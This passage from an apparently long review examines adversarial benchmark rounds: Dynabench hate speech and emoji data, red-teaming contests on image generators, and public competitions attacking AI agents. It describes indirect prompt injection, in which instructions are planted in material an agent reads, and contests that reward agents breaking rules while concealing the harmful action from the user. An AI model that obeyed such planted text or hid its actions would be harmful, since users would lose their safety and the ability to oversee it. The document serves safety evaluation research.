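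Training on round 1 raised M2's score on that round's test set by 45 points, but M2 did slightly worse than M1 on round 3 and no better on round 4. Training on messages that annotators wrote without guidance was little help with messages modelled on real hate.

Adding round 2 made much more difference. M3 beat M2 by 14 points on round 4, although neither model had seen data from that round. The researchers had weighted the round 2 data heavily, repeating it 100 times in M3's training set. But even a model trained on round 2 alone scored 74.9 on the round 4 test, while one trained on round 4 alone scored only 69.6. The assigned attack types and the perturbations both first appeared in round 2, so it is hard to tell which made that round's data so useful.

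M4's score of 92.0 on round 1 is a poor guide to how it would perform against a new attack, because it had trained on other messages from that round. Its 76.0 on round 4 is more informative, because it had not trained on round 4 data and the annotators had been trying to fool M4 itself. M3 scored only 1.1 points lower on the same test, which is about as much as scores vary between training runs.

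### HateCheck and its overlap with round 2

Vidgen and colleagues also used HateCheck, a test set from outside the rounds. Its 3,728 short messages are divided into 29 tests, each of which checks one specific ability. Eighteen tests cover ways of expressing hate, such as threats or misspelt slurs. The other 11 use harmless messages that resemble hate, such as a sentence that quotes a slur to condemn it.

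Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for M1 to 95% for M4. M1 did worse than a program that flagged every message, which would have scored 69% because 69% of the messages are hateful. Google's Perspective, the best of the systems originally tested on HateCheck, classified 77% of all messages correctly but only 48% of the harmless ones. M4 classified 95% of the hateful messages and 93% of the harmless ones correctly.

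The improvement was not steady. M2 recognised 91% of the hateful messages but only 67% of the harmless ones, on which M1 had done better. Round 1, the only Dynabench data M2 was trained on, was 65% hateful and contained no perturbations, which may have led the model to flag too many harmless messages.

However, HateCheck was not as independent as an outside test should be. Vidgen and colleagues warn that the attack types they assigned in round 2 exploit weaknesses similar to those HateCheck tests for. They found no exact copies of HateCheck messages in their data, and 21 matches when they ignored capital letters and punctuation, which is too few to explain a gain of 35 points. The more serious problem is that annotators spent a whole round writing the kinds of messages HateCheck uses. Vidgen and his co-author Zeerak Waseem had also helped to create HateCheck, so the two projects shared ideas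 about what makes hate hard to detect.

The gain is still worth having, because a moderation system should be able to tell a slur from a sentence condemning it. But M4's 95% on HateCheck doesn't mean it would classify 95% of new messages correctly, and it got only about three-quarters of round 4 right. Vidgen and colleagues say a good HateCheck score shows that a model lacks particular weaknesses, not that it is strong in general.

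### Three more rounds, with emoji

In May and June 2021, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) ran three more rounds on Dynabench for *Hatemoji*, on hate expressed with emoji, which were rare in the earlier rounds. People can replace a group's name with an emoji, replace a threatening verb with a weapon emoji, or make a neutral sentence hateful by adding a disgusted face.

In three weekly rounds, which Kirk and colleagues numbered 5 to 7, ten annotators wrote messages with at least one emoji, and two others checked each message. The annotators then wrote a perturbation of each message by changing either the emoji or the text around it. The rounds produced 5,912 entries, split evenly between hateful and non-hateful, and between original messages and perturbations. The first target was a DeBERTa model, a successor to RoBERTa, trained on the public datasets and all four text rounds.

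That model failed badly. Its error rate was over 60%, about 35 points higher than the rate in round 4 and higher even than in round 1. (Kirk and colleagues count only original entries, not perturbations.) After one round of retraining the rate fell by 24 points, and after another by just one point. The F1 scores follow the same pattern:

| Model | Emoji test sets, rounds 5–7 | Text test sets, rounds 1–4 | Accuracy on HatemojiCheck |
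|---|---|---|---|
| Before any emoji round | 49.0 | 84.7 | 77.9% |
| After round 5 | 76.9 | 83.7 | 87.9% |
| After round 6 | 76.2 | 84.2 | 86.7% |
| After round 7 | 75.5 | 84.4 | 87.1% |

HatemojiCheck is a set of 3,930 test cases that Kirk and colleagues modelled on HateCheck. Retraining raised accuracy from 3% to between 70% and 79% on the cases where emoji replace the words for both the group and the threat or insult. The retrained models lost a point or less on the text rounds.

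Fewer than 2,000 new messages therefore closed most of a gap that four rounds of text had left, and that could not be seen from the first model's score of 84.7 on those rounds. This is the best evidence from Dynabench that a new round can be worth running even when a model does well on the old ones. It helped that Kirk and colleagues already knew where to look, since racist emoji were common on social media and they had studied examples from Twitter before designing their test.

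The later emoji rounds improved the models much less. Annotators moved from replacing group names with emoji in the first of these rounds to irony and mockery in the last, but retraining on the new messages brought no further gain on the emoji test sets. Some false alarms also remained. The models retrained after rounds 5 and 6 still flagged as hateful more than half of the harmless HatemojiCheck sentences that consist of "My new manager is" followed by the name of a group.

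### How the models did on other people's tests

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models, including four RoBERTa models from the Dynabench rounds. Judging by their HateCheck scores, these are M1 to M4. The table compares the first and last of them with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024. All scores are macro F1.

| Test | M1 | M4 | GPT-4o |
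|---|---|---|---|
| Dynabench, all four rounds | 58.3 | 81.0 | 57.3 |
| HateCheck | 62.4 | 94.9 | 73.9 |
| HateXplain, social media posts | 69.9 | 70.8 | 57.3 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 61.5 | 64.9 | 48.2 |
| Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 | 59.8 | 59.2 | 70.8 |
| Sentences with newly coined words | 64.5 | 57.4 | 66.4 |

M4 made large gains over M1 only on the Dynabench test sets and HateCheck. It had trained on messages from three of the four Dynabench rounds, and HateCheck overlaps with round 2. On the other tests it gained at most about three points, and on newly coined words it lost seven. These datasets apply different definitions of hate, which limits how well any one classifier can do on all of them. Even so, the rounds seem to have made the model much better at adversarial messages but little better at ordinary posts.

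GPT-4o scored 57.3 on the Dynabench messages, nearly 24 points below M4, but this is weak evidence about whether it could apply the annotators' definition of hate if given it. Di Bonaventura and colleagues asked the language models to classify each text as "respectful" or "toxic" without providing that definition. Many of the Dynabench messages count as harmless only because they do not attack a protected group. In round 2, for example, annotators were asked to write personal insults and swearing under the label "not hate". A model can sensibly call such a message toxic and be marked wrong.

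Definitions of hate speech remain a problem for anyone who uses this data. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) tests moderation models on the Dynabench messages, HateCheck and two other datasets, and points out that the definition varies among the four.

*PersonaHate* (2026) gives a rough comparison of a RoBERTa trained through the four rounds with newer models on other people's data. The RoBERTa model averaged an F1 of 75.2 on four hate speech datasets, against 78.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and between 73.1 and 80.8 for all six commercial language models tested. That is surprisingly close to the commercial models for a small model from 2021. But one of the four datasets, a collection of tweets by Davidson and colleagues, was among the public data used to train M1 and its successors. This contamination was probably accidental, but it changed the ranking. Without that dataset, the RoBERTa model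 averages 72.8, behind all six commercial models, which then range from 74.2 to 80.2.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models on HateCheck in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. When the question was about hate speech, their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless messages, was between 95.3% and 96.6%. M4's would have been 94% in 2021. Overall scores on HateCheck now do little to separate good classifiers, and the newer models may have seen the test in training because it has been public since 2020.

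The overall scores also don't show an old weakness in detecting hate against women. Many HateCheck sentences appear in seven versions that differ only in the group they mention, so Wang and Song could compare a model's answers across groups. Hy4 missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. Hy4 missed the version about women for 30 sentences. For 22 of them, it explained that version as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but recognised an attack on a protected group in at least one other version. HateCheck's definition of hate lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding that definition to the prompt did not close the gap.

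## How does the method work on models that generate text and images?

The target models in the hate speech rounds labelled every message, so an annotator had fooled the model whenever the label was wrong. A chatbot or image generator produces a reply or a picture instead of a label, so organisers need a way to judge whether the output is harmful. They have used paid raters, computer programs and other AI models, all of which make mistakes.

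Chance also affects results more than it does with classifiers, which normally give the same message the same label every time. Most generative models pick their output partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed when sent again. A single attempt, whether it succeeds or fails, therefore doesn't establish how vulnerable a generative model is. Organisers have to report how often attacks succeed, and that rate depends heavily on what they count.

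### Counting tries and counting people

The usual measure is the attack success rate. It can be defined in at least two ways:

- attack success rate per attempt = successful attempts ÷ all attempts
- attack success rate per attacker = people who succeed at least once ÷ all people who try

If someone other than the attacker confirms the successes, the first of these is much the same thing as a validated model error rate.

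Suppose 50 people each try 20 times to get harmful output from a chatbot, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 3%. If 20 different people had those successes, the rate per attacker is 40%, but if two experts had all of them, it is 4%. The rate per attempt helps a company estimate how much harmful output a given number of attacks will produce, while the rate per attacker is closer to the chance that a determined person will succeed.

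A low success rate per attempt offers little protection when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 92% chance in 500. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent. People learn from their failures, and some attackers are much better than others.

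Some organisers also count broken scenarios, meaning those in which at least one person has succeeded. That count can only rise during a contest, so it depends on how long people tried as well as how vulnerable the model was.

### From chatbots to image generators

Xu and colleagues were among the first to collect attacks on models that generate text. Their dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, contains 5,784 conversations in which crowd workers tried to provoke chatbots. Anthropic ran a larger study in 2022, in which crowd workers made 38,961 attempts to draw harmful replies from its language models and rated their own success. Among models trained with human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack than smaller ones, while the other kinds showed no clear trend with size. Both projects compared models that existed at the time and did not run new rounds as newer models appeared.

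The first large effort on image generators was a challenge hosted on Dynabench and proposed in *Adversarial Nibbler* (2023). Participants searched for data that exposed problems in fixed models, whereas in an ordinary machine learning contest the data are fixed and participants improve the model. The organisers wanted prompts that look harmless but lead to harmful pictures, because filters for obviously dangerous words will miss them.

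In a longer paper with the same title, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) report on the first round, which ran from July to October 2023. A participant typed a prompt and saw up to 12 images from five models (DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion), in random order and without the models' names. If one of the images was harmful, the participant could submit it with the prompt and answer four questions about the attack and the harm. 214 people tried 12,087 different prompts, and 88 of them submitted 1,518 prompt-image pairs, more than a third of which came from one person.

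On most Dynabench tasks, participants check each other's work. Quaye and colleagues thought it unethical to require this with disturbing pictures, so they hired 14 professional raters, five of whom judged each submission. A participant earned a fifth of a point for every rater who found the prompt safe and the image unsafe. The organisers then multiplied each person's total by a creativity score. Unlike the bonuses in *Adversarial NLI*, this score rewarded people for covering many topics and many kinds of failure.

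The raters judged about 70% of the submitted images harmful. That figure may be too high, because an image counted as safe only if at least three of the five raters called it safe, so an "unsure" vote counted against it. The raters also judged nearly half of the prompts unsafe. The challenge had set out to collect safe prompts that produced harmful images, but only about 31% of submissions fit that description, according to the published counts.

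Participants and raters disagreed most about stereotypes:

| Type of harm | Submissions given this label by the participant | Submissions given this label by at least three of five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit images | 821 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic images | 322 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 3 |

Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds strongly affect what they see as a stereotype. The raters were probably less diverse than the participants, so a low count from them isn't good evidence that the models rarely produced stereotypes. Majority voting works badly for identifying stereotypes, though it works tolerably well for nudity.

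Quaye and colleagues also ran the submissions through a set of automatic safety classifiers, which passed 14% of the images that the human majority had judged harmful and flagged about an eighth of those it had judged safe. These errors partly cancel out, so the classifiers and the human majority judged similar shares of the images harmful (64% and 70%), but not exactly the same images.

This disagreement is a lasting problem for anyone who wants to use the prompts as a test set. A labeled hate speech message can be used to score any later classifier immediately, whereas each new image model generates new images that someone has to judge. Quaye and colleagues advise developers to have people check at least a sample of these images.

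The organisers kept the challenge open and planned further rounds, and the collection later grew to 3,025 pairs. Quaye and colleagues deliberately did not break down the failures by model, so the collection can't show whether newer image models fail less often.

The challenge attracted almost nobody from Africa. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) took a similar interface to universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India. They used a different mix of models, including Google's Imagen and Muse. They trained students in AI safety and asked them to draw on local customs and the languages they normally use. Over 12 weeks, 524 people submitted 26,139 pairs, which faculty supervisors checked.

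The total is weak evidence of how often the models fail, because each university had a contract to produce 5,000 prompts. The kinds of failure are more interesting. Some Nigerian participants flagged a picture of a cat's eye as harmful because they associated cats with witchcraft. A professional rater elsewhere would almost certainly have marked it safe, as would any classifier trained on that rater's judgements. Rastogi and colleagues found that the prompts formed distinct regional groups and covered a wider range of cultures and languages than those from the earlier challenge. Some of this difference must come from the instructions, since the researchers encouraged students to write about their surroundings.

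### Public competitions against AI agents

The largest human-written collections now target AI agents, models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long public challenge, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attack attempts on 22 models.

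The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with a simulated workplace, a set of tools and a rule that the attacker had to make the agent break. One agent, for example, handled medical records and was not supposed to reveal one patient's file to another. Attackers could talk to the agent directly or use indirect prompt injection, placing instructions in material the agent reads while working. They did not know which model they were attacking. New scenarios appeared each week.

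AI systems judged the submissions first, and human experts from the British and American AI safety institutes settled appeals. This probably favours the attackers a little, because wrong rejections are the only mistakes anyone has a reason to appeal. The organisers later used a stricter AI judge to choose attacks for a test set, which suggests that they did not fully trust the first decisions.

More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The reported average is 12.7% because it counts successes per user session, and one session can contain several attempts. Every model broke its rules at least once in every type of behaviour that the challenge targeted.

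The organisers turned the results into a test set, the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, by taking up to five good attacks for each combination of model and scenario. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, the maximum was 4,840 attacks. They ended up with 4,700, so nearly every combination must have had all five.

They then ran these attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the challenge, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models failed in nearly all of them. The test's usefulness for ranking models therefore depends on the number of tries, because at ten tries nearly all the models have similar failure rates. These figures do not estimate an ordinary attacker's chance of success, since every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model.

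A new round requires people to write new attacks for the models being tested, so running old attacks on two unfamiliar models does not count as one. A second Gray Swan competition came closer to a new round. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a three-week contest with 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 464 participants made 271,588 unique attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The scenarios were new, and the rules for winning were stricter. An attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user.

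In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, which is a highly reliable check. An AI model then scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 against written criteria, and the reply had to score above 7 for the attack to pass. Dziemian and colleagues chose this threshold from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only around half of those also passed the reply check, so its official attack success rate was 8.5%.

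This was the highest rate among the 13 models. The lowest was 0.5%, for Claude Opus 4.5, but participants broke that model in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off, so participants would probably have broken Opus in more scenarios with more time.

The table shows how much the rate depends on the denominator. The first three rates rely on participants' own judgement of the images, and they are low estimates because participants did not have to submit every harmful image they saw.

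| Contest | What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Nibbler, first round | Images generated | 1.0% |
| | Different prompts tried | 10.3% |
| | People who tried at least one prompt | 41% |
| Agent challenge, 2025 | Attempts | 3.4% |
| | User sessions | 12.7% |
| Second agent competition | Attempts, all models | 3.2% |
| | Attacks that participants submitted for judging | 12.8% |
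| | Attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| | Scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% |

Neither agent contest reports a rate per attacker, which would be useful because skill was very uneven. Dziemian and colleagues note that a few participants had a disproportionate effect on the results. They also found five families of near-identical attacks that worked in several scenarios with only small changes. In four of the five, a single person wrote every attack. The largest family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The same models may look considerably safer in a round that does not attract such a person.

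### Old attacks on newer models

Dziemian and colleagues also made a test set of 2,679 successful attacks and ran it on the 13 models from the competition and two others. Many attacks that had worked on a model failed when the researchers repeated them on that same model. For the Claude and GPT families, which were among the hardest to break, at least half of the attacks worked again.

In the 2019 dialogue study, the target classifier scored zero on the messages that had got past it, however often anyone ran the test. A generative model, by contrast, will resist some attacks that have already worked on it, because the first success was partly luck. The attack success rate on a collected test set should therefore drop on a second run even if nobody has changed the model, so a developer who sees a drop after a safety update can't credit all of it to the update.

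The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against the newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, and 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The older model was at a disadvantage, since some attacks were in the set only because they had worked on it. But the researchers took at most nine attacks per model and scenario, so no more than 369 of the 2,679 attacks can have come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those had succeeded again, the success rate on the rest would still have been about 36%. Gemini 3 Pro was evidently better at resisting attacks that people had written for older models. People attacking it directly would probably have succeeded less than 16% of the time, because the set contains only attacks that had already worked on at least one model. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45% of attacks from the set succeeded, compared with 8.5% of attempts in the competition.

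How well an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had first beaten. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A test set built from attacks on weak models will therefore make strong models look safer than they are, which is a good reason to include the strongest available model among the targets of each round. This effect improved Opus's own score on the full set, 2.5%, because most of the attacks came from less robust models.

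Dziemian and colleagues hope to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. They keep most of the attacks private. They released 95 that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models, shared others with the companies whose models were involved, and gave the full data to the British and American government institutes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a similar plan for its own test set, with a private leaderboard that future competitions would update. Keeping the items private should slow contamination, but outsiders then have to take their quality largely on trust.

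### Bots that attack other bots

*Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon contest in which people built bots to write the attacks instead of writing them themselves. Ten university teams competed in four tournaments. Five teams built bots that tried to get a coding assistant to write insecure code or help with cyberattacks, and the other five built assistants that were meant to refuse such requests and still be useful. In each tournament, every attacker held 200 conversations of at most five exchanges with every defender. Of the 20,000 conversations across all four tournaments, 19,683 were complete.

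The judging had two stages. First, a program scanned any code the defender had written, and the attacker won if it found even one security flaw. Such programs often raise false alarms, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge, so some defenders must have lost conversations in which their code was fine. If the program found nothing, three people with cybersecurity experience decided by majority vote whether the defender had helped with something malicious.

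The experts often disagreed. They were unanimous on 73% of the 3,900 conversations in the published agreement figures, but most of these were easy cases in which the defender had plainly behaved well. The attacker won 593 of the conversations by majority vote, and the experts were unanimous on only 224 of those, or 38%. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.385. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since the organisers had revised the guidelines five times and drew on 30 experts. People who know the subject well disagree about when an explanation becomes help for an attacker.

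To score attackers, the organisers multiplied each one's success rate by a measure of how varied its successful attacks were, which penalised bots that repeated themselves. A defender could have won every conversation by refusing to answer, so the organisers also tested each defender on harmless coding tasks and multiplied its score by the fourth power of the result. A defender that blocked 95% of attacks but kept only 90% of its usefulness would score about 62 instead of 95.

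Among the generative studies here, this one comes closest to the original loop of attack, repair and renewed attack. Teams saw the judged conversations after each tournament and could improve their systems before the next. But all defenders started from the same 8-billion-parameter model that Amazon supplied, so later tournaments tested better defences around that model, not newer models.

Goyal and colleagues found that the attackers' rankings changed considerably between tournaments. They think this was partly because a successful bot revealed its best attacks, which defenders then learned to block. Attackers also increasingly sought insecure code, which was easier to obtain than help with cyberattacks. To counter this, the organisers recommend that future tournaments reward balanced results across the two. Otherwise a later round may contain fewer failures of one kind only because attackers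 have stopped looking for them.

Goyal and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the conversations in which the defender had behaved well. Afterward, the share of its code that passed a security test rose from 72.6% to 86.0%, and the share of malicious requests it refused on a separate test rose from 57.1% to 73.9%. These tests did not measure whether the model had also started refusing harmless requests, which is a risk of training on so many refusals.

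### Test sets that models write

*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to produce new safety tests without people writing the prompts. Anyone can rerun the procedure with little human effort. It starts with 200 plainly worded harmful requests from an existing test set called HarmBench. Published attack programs rewrite each request in many ways, with the help of four small open models called development models. The procedure then tries all the rewritten prompts on the development models and keeps 500, mainly those that succeeded against the most models. Every model tested gets the same 500 prompts, so the results are easier to compare than those of attack programs that write different prompts for each model.

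Much of the test's effectiveness comes from how prompts are selected from the pool. On ten models that were not used to build the test, the original HarmBench requests succeeded 18.4% of the time, compared with 53.1% for prompts picked at random and 81.8% for the best selection. The prompts worked on larger and newer models than the four used to build the test, and on models from other companies, but only 7% succeeded on one specially modified version of Llama 3.

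A very high success rate can make a test less useful, because if nearly every prompt breaks nearly every model, the models get similar scores and the test distinguishes them no better than a saturated one does. Zhang and colleagues counted the pairs of models whose scores clearly differed. The share was 71% with the most aggressive prompt selection and 84% with a gentler method that picked the best prompts for each of the 200 requests in turn. The gentler method also lowered the average success rate to 73.3%.

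Zhang and colleagues also tested renewal directly by building a second test that shared no prompts with the first. The two tests ranked the ten models in nearly the same order, with a Kendall correlation of 0.82 (only four of the 45 pairs of models changed places). This agreement is encouraging for anyone who needs to replace a leaked test, but it is not very surprising, because both tests came from the same 200 requests, attack programs and four development models. The result shows that the procedure gives stable rankings when repeated, but not whether it would detect a new kind of weakness in next year's models. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers can keep the procedure current by adding new attack programs and development models as they appear, and they found that adding either made the prompts more effective.

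A harder limit is that the procedure can only find new ways of making the 200 requests on its list. It would not have come up with the cat's eye, since nobody had listed that as a harm, and an AI judge would have had no reason to object to the picture. Human attackers can be limited in the same way. Participants in the agent competitions also worked from a fixed list of scenarios, and they put much of their effort into reusing what had already worked. But they could invent new methods of attack, whereas Zhang and colleagues deliberately used methods that other researchers had published.

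There is little direct evidence on whether automatic renewal finds the same failures as people do. Quaye and colleagues argue that automated attacks miss subtle harms, but they compared human and machine judgements of the same images, not human and machine attacks. Rastogi and colleagues compared two groups of people. Zhang and colleagues compared their prompts with older test sets and with individual attack programs, and they say their procedure does not replace human or automated red-teaming. None of these studies ran a fair comparison, in which people and programs would attack the same models with the same goals and one panel would judge both sets of results without knowing which was which.

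## Does a fresh round escape overfitting, and for how long?

A model cannot have memorised newly written messages, so a fresh round removes the simplest kind of overfitting. But the model's score can still be inflated if it has adapted to the style in which organisers collected earlier items, the writers' habits, or the particular weaknesses that the last round attacked. New items may share all of these with the old ones.

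### Four things a model can overfit to

Memorisation of exact test items is the easiest form of overfitting to escape. New items prevent it until the organisers publish them. *M-GATE* (2026), which describes a multilingual test of language models, notes that contamination cannot be undone, and its makers keep their test items private and release only examples. An adversarial round against a commercial model can't be entirely private, because the company that runs the model receives every prompt the annotators send.

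Collection style is harder to escape. Every test has one, which comes from its source material and instructions. *Adversarial NLI* gives an unusually clear measurement of its effect. Nie and colleagues trained one version of RoBERTa on the statements alone, without the passages they were about. That model should score about 33%, the level of guessing, unless the wording of a statement reveals the answer. The table compares it with models that saw the passages. All four models were trained on all three rounds and on older inference data.

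| Model | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| RoBERTa, statements only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

In rounds 2 and 3, hiding the passages lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by less than three points. RoBERTa must have learned to use clues in the statements from the rounds' own training data, because a statements-only model trained on two ordinary inference sets scored between 29% and 33%, no better than guessing. Nie and colleagues take the small drop as a sign of how difficult the later rounds were. That may be right, but the drop also means that a model trained on one part of a round could beat guessing by about 10 points on the other part without doing the task.

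New items written under the same instructions would probably contain the same clues. To remove them, organisers have to change the instructions or the source material, as they did in each of the first four hate speech rounds on Dynabench.

Annotators also have habits that a model can learn, such as a favourite insult or sentence pattern. A new round helps with this only if new people write it. In *Adversarial NLI*, training on other examples by the same writers raised scores by about four points.

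A model can also overfit to the weaknesses that the last round exposed, and new rounds help most with this problem. After training on the first two rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, one version of BERT scored 57.3% and 45.2% on their test portions but 33.4% on round 3, which is no better than guessing. Writers in round 3 were not targeting BERT, so the way the examples were collected did not guarantee this low score. Some of the drop must come from the new kinds of passage in that round. But anyone with only the first two test portions would have thought the model had learned much more than it had.

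The writers had also changed their methods. An expert sorted 500 items from each round by the reasoning they required. The share involving numbers or dates fell from 38% in round 1 to 10% in round 3, while the share that depended on word meanings rose from 13% to 27%. The paper's text and table give slightly different figures for round 3, but both show the same trend. The new passages may also explain some of this shift, since encyclopedia articles are full of dates.

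Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, warn that annotators may concentrate on a few properties of the target model and give too much weight to rare events. The results in the table above suggest this. RoBERTa beat BERT by 16 points on round 1, which annotators wrote against BERT, but by less than a point on rounds 2 and 3, which they wrote against RoBERTa. XLNet, which was never a target, came first in both. A fresh round can therefore still be a lopsided test, because it partly reflects one model's faults.

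### How picking the best model inflates a score

A test can also flatter a model that has never seen its items, if a developer uses the test to choose among many models.

Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a hate speech classifier, and every version would misclassify exactly 10% of all the messages the test stands for. The test has 1,000 items. By luck, some versions will get slightly more of them right than others. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this luck, is

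√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points.

The best of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors better than the mean. The best-scoring version will therefore appear to have an error rate of about 7.6%, which is 2.4 points below its true rate. If the developer reports that figure, the apparent improvement is due to chance, even though nobody has cheated and no item has leaked.

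A fresh set of 1,000 items removes the gain completely. The chosen version is no more likely than the others to do well on the new items by chance, so its expected error rate returns to 10%. This lasts only until the developer uses the new set to choose among another 100 versions, when the same 2.4-point gain returns.

The size of the gain depends mainly on the number of items. It would be about 5 points with 200 items and less than 1 point with 10,000. The number of versions matters less. Increasing it from 100 to 1,000 on the original test would raise the gain only from 2.4 points to about 3.

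The calculation assumes that the versions' scores are independent, which overstates the gain. Versions of one classifier tend to fail on the same messages, so their scores are correlated. With a correlation of 0.75, the gain would be half as large, or 1.2 points. But a developer who reads the failed items and designs the next version around them can gain far more than by luck alone.

### How long *Adversarial NLI* stayed hard

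*Adversarial NLI*, the best-documented case of what happens to human-written adversarial rounds after publication, stayed hard for a long time. At release, the best score on the round 3 test was XLNet's 48.3%. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that the smaller versions of the model did no better than guessing on round 3. The largest version, given a few worked examples, closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best score at the time, which puts it at roughly 40%.

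Four years later, in *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models on the round 3 development items, which accompany the test set. Even the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, did not exceed 70%, while the best models reached 80% to 90% on some of the study's other inference tests. GLUE, by contrast, stayed difficult for models for about a year.

One possible reason the test lasted this long, other than the quality of its items, is that model developers neglected it. Madaan and colleagues found that the GPT-3 paper was the only release paper for a major language model to report a score on any test of this type. Developers have little reason to tune their models to a test that nobody competes on. They would not neglect a prominent safety test in the same way.

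Another possible explanation is that some of the remaining answers marked wrong may not be wrong. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 wrong answers by Llama 3.1 405B on an ordinary inference test and found some ambiguity in every one. They did not do the same for *Adversarial NLI*, but Nie and colleagues' expert flagged only 3% to 4% of its items as ambiguous or debatable. Ambiguity therefore probably explains a small part of the missing 30 points, unless the expert was lenient.

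Madaan and colleagues also looked for contamination and concluded that it had not raised the scores. Their evidence is weak for *Adversarial NLI* because too few items were clean for a reliable comparison. Their method flags any item that shares eight consecutive tokens with the training data, and almost every item did, probably because the passages came from public sources.

*Adversarial NLI* scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) say in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* that developers have moved to broader reasoning tests and seldom report results on inference sets. Their own study covers five small models on three other sets. The 2024 results came from base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so newer models may well do much better. It is therefore unclear whether *Adversarial NLI* is still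 hard for the leading models.

Its record at least counts against the idea that adversarial tests wear out unusually fast. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, mention that adversarially filtered datasets can saturate faster than static ones, citing a 2020 paper by Taori and colleagues. But in adversarial filtering, a program discards the items in an existing dataset that are easy for a given model. Nobody writes new items, and no annotator sees a model's answers, so the remark is not a finding about human-written rounds.

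If a test keeps only the items that one model got wrong, some of its difficulty is specific to that model, and a different model may score much better straight away. The round 1 test of *Adversarial NLI* kept only items that BERT got wrong, so BERT was bound to score zero. RoBERTa scored 47.6% on it with no training on any of the rounds. That is well above guessing but far below the 92.6% RoBERTa scored on an ordinary inference test, so most of the difficulty was not specific to BERT.

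### Public prompts against new ones

The most direct evidence in safety comes from guardrail models, which screen messages to a chatbot and block harmful ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Every model with a published comparison did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 points. Young suggests that guardrails may have overfitted to public tests.

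The public set's larger share of harmless prompts exaggerates many of these gaps. The published counts imply that about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guardrail that lets nearly everything through will get the harmless prompts right, so it will seem to do much better on the public set. Young also reports each model's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts separately, so we can calculate the gap for harmful prompts alone. The last column gives this gap as a range because the results for the ten harmless new prompts are not published separately.

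| Guardrail | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Reported gap, points | Gap on harmful prompts only, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 39 to 48 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
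| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |

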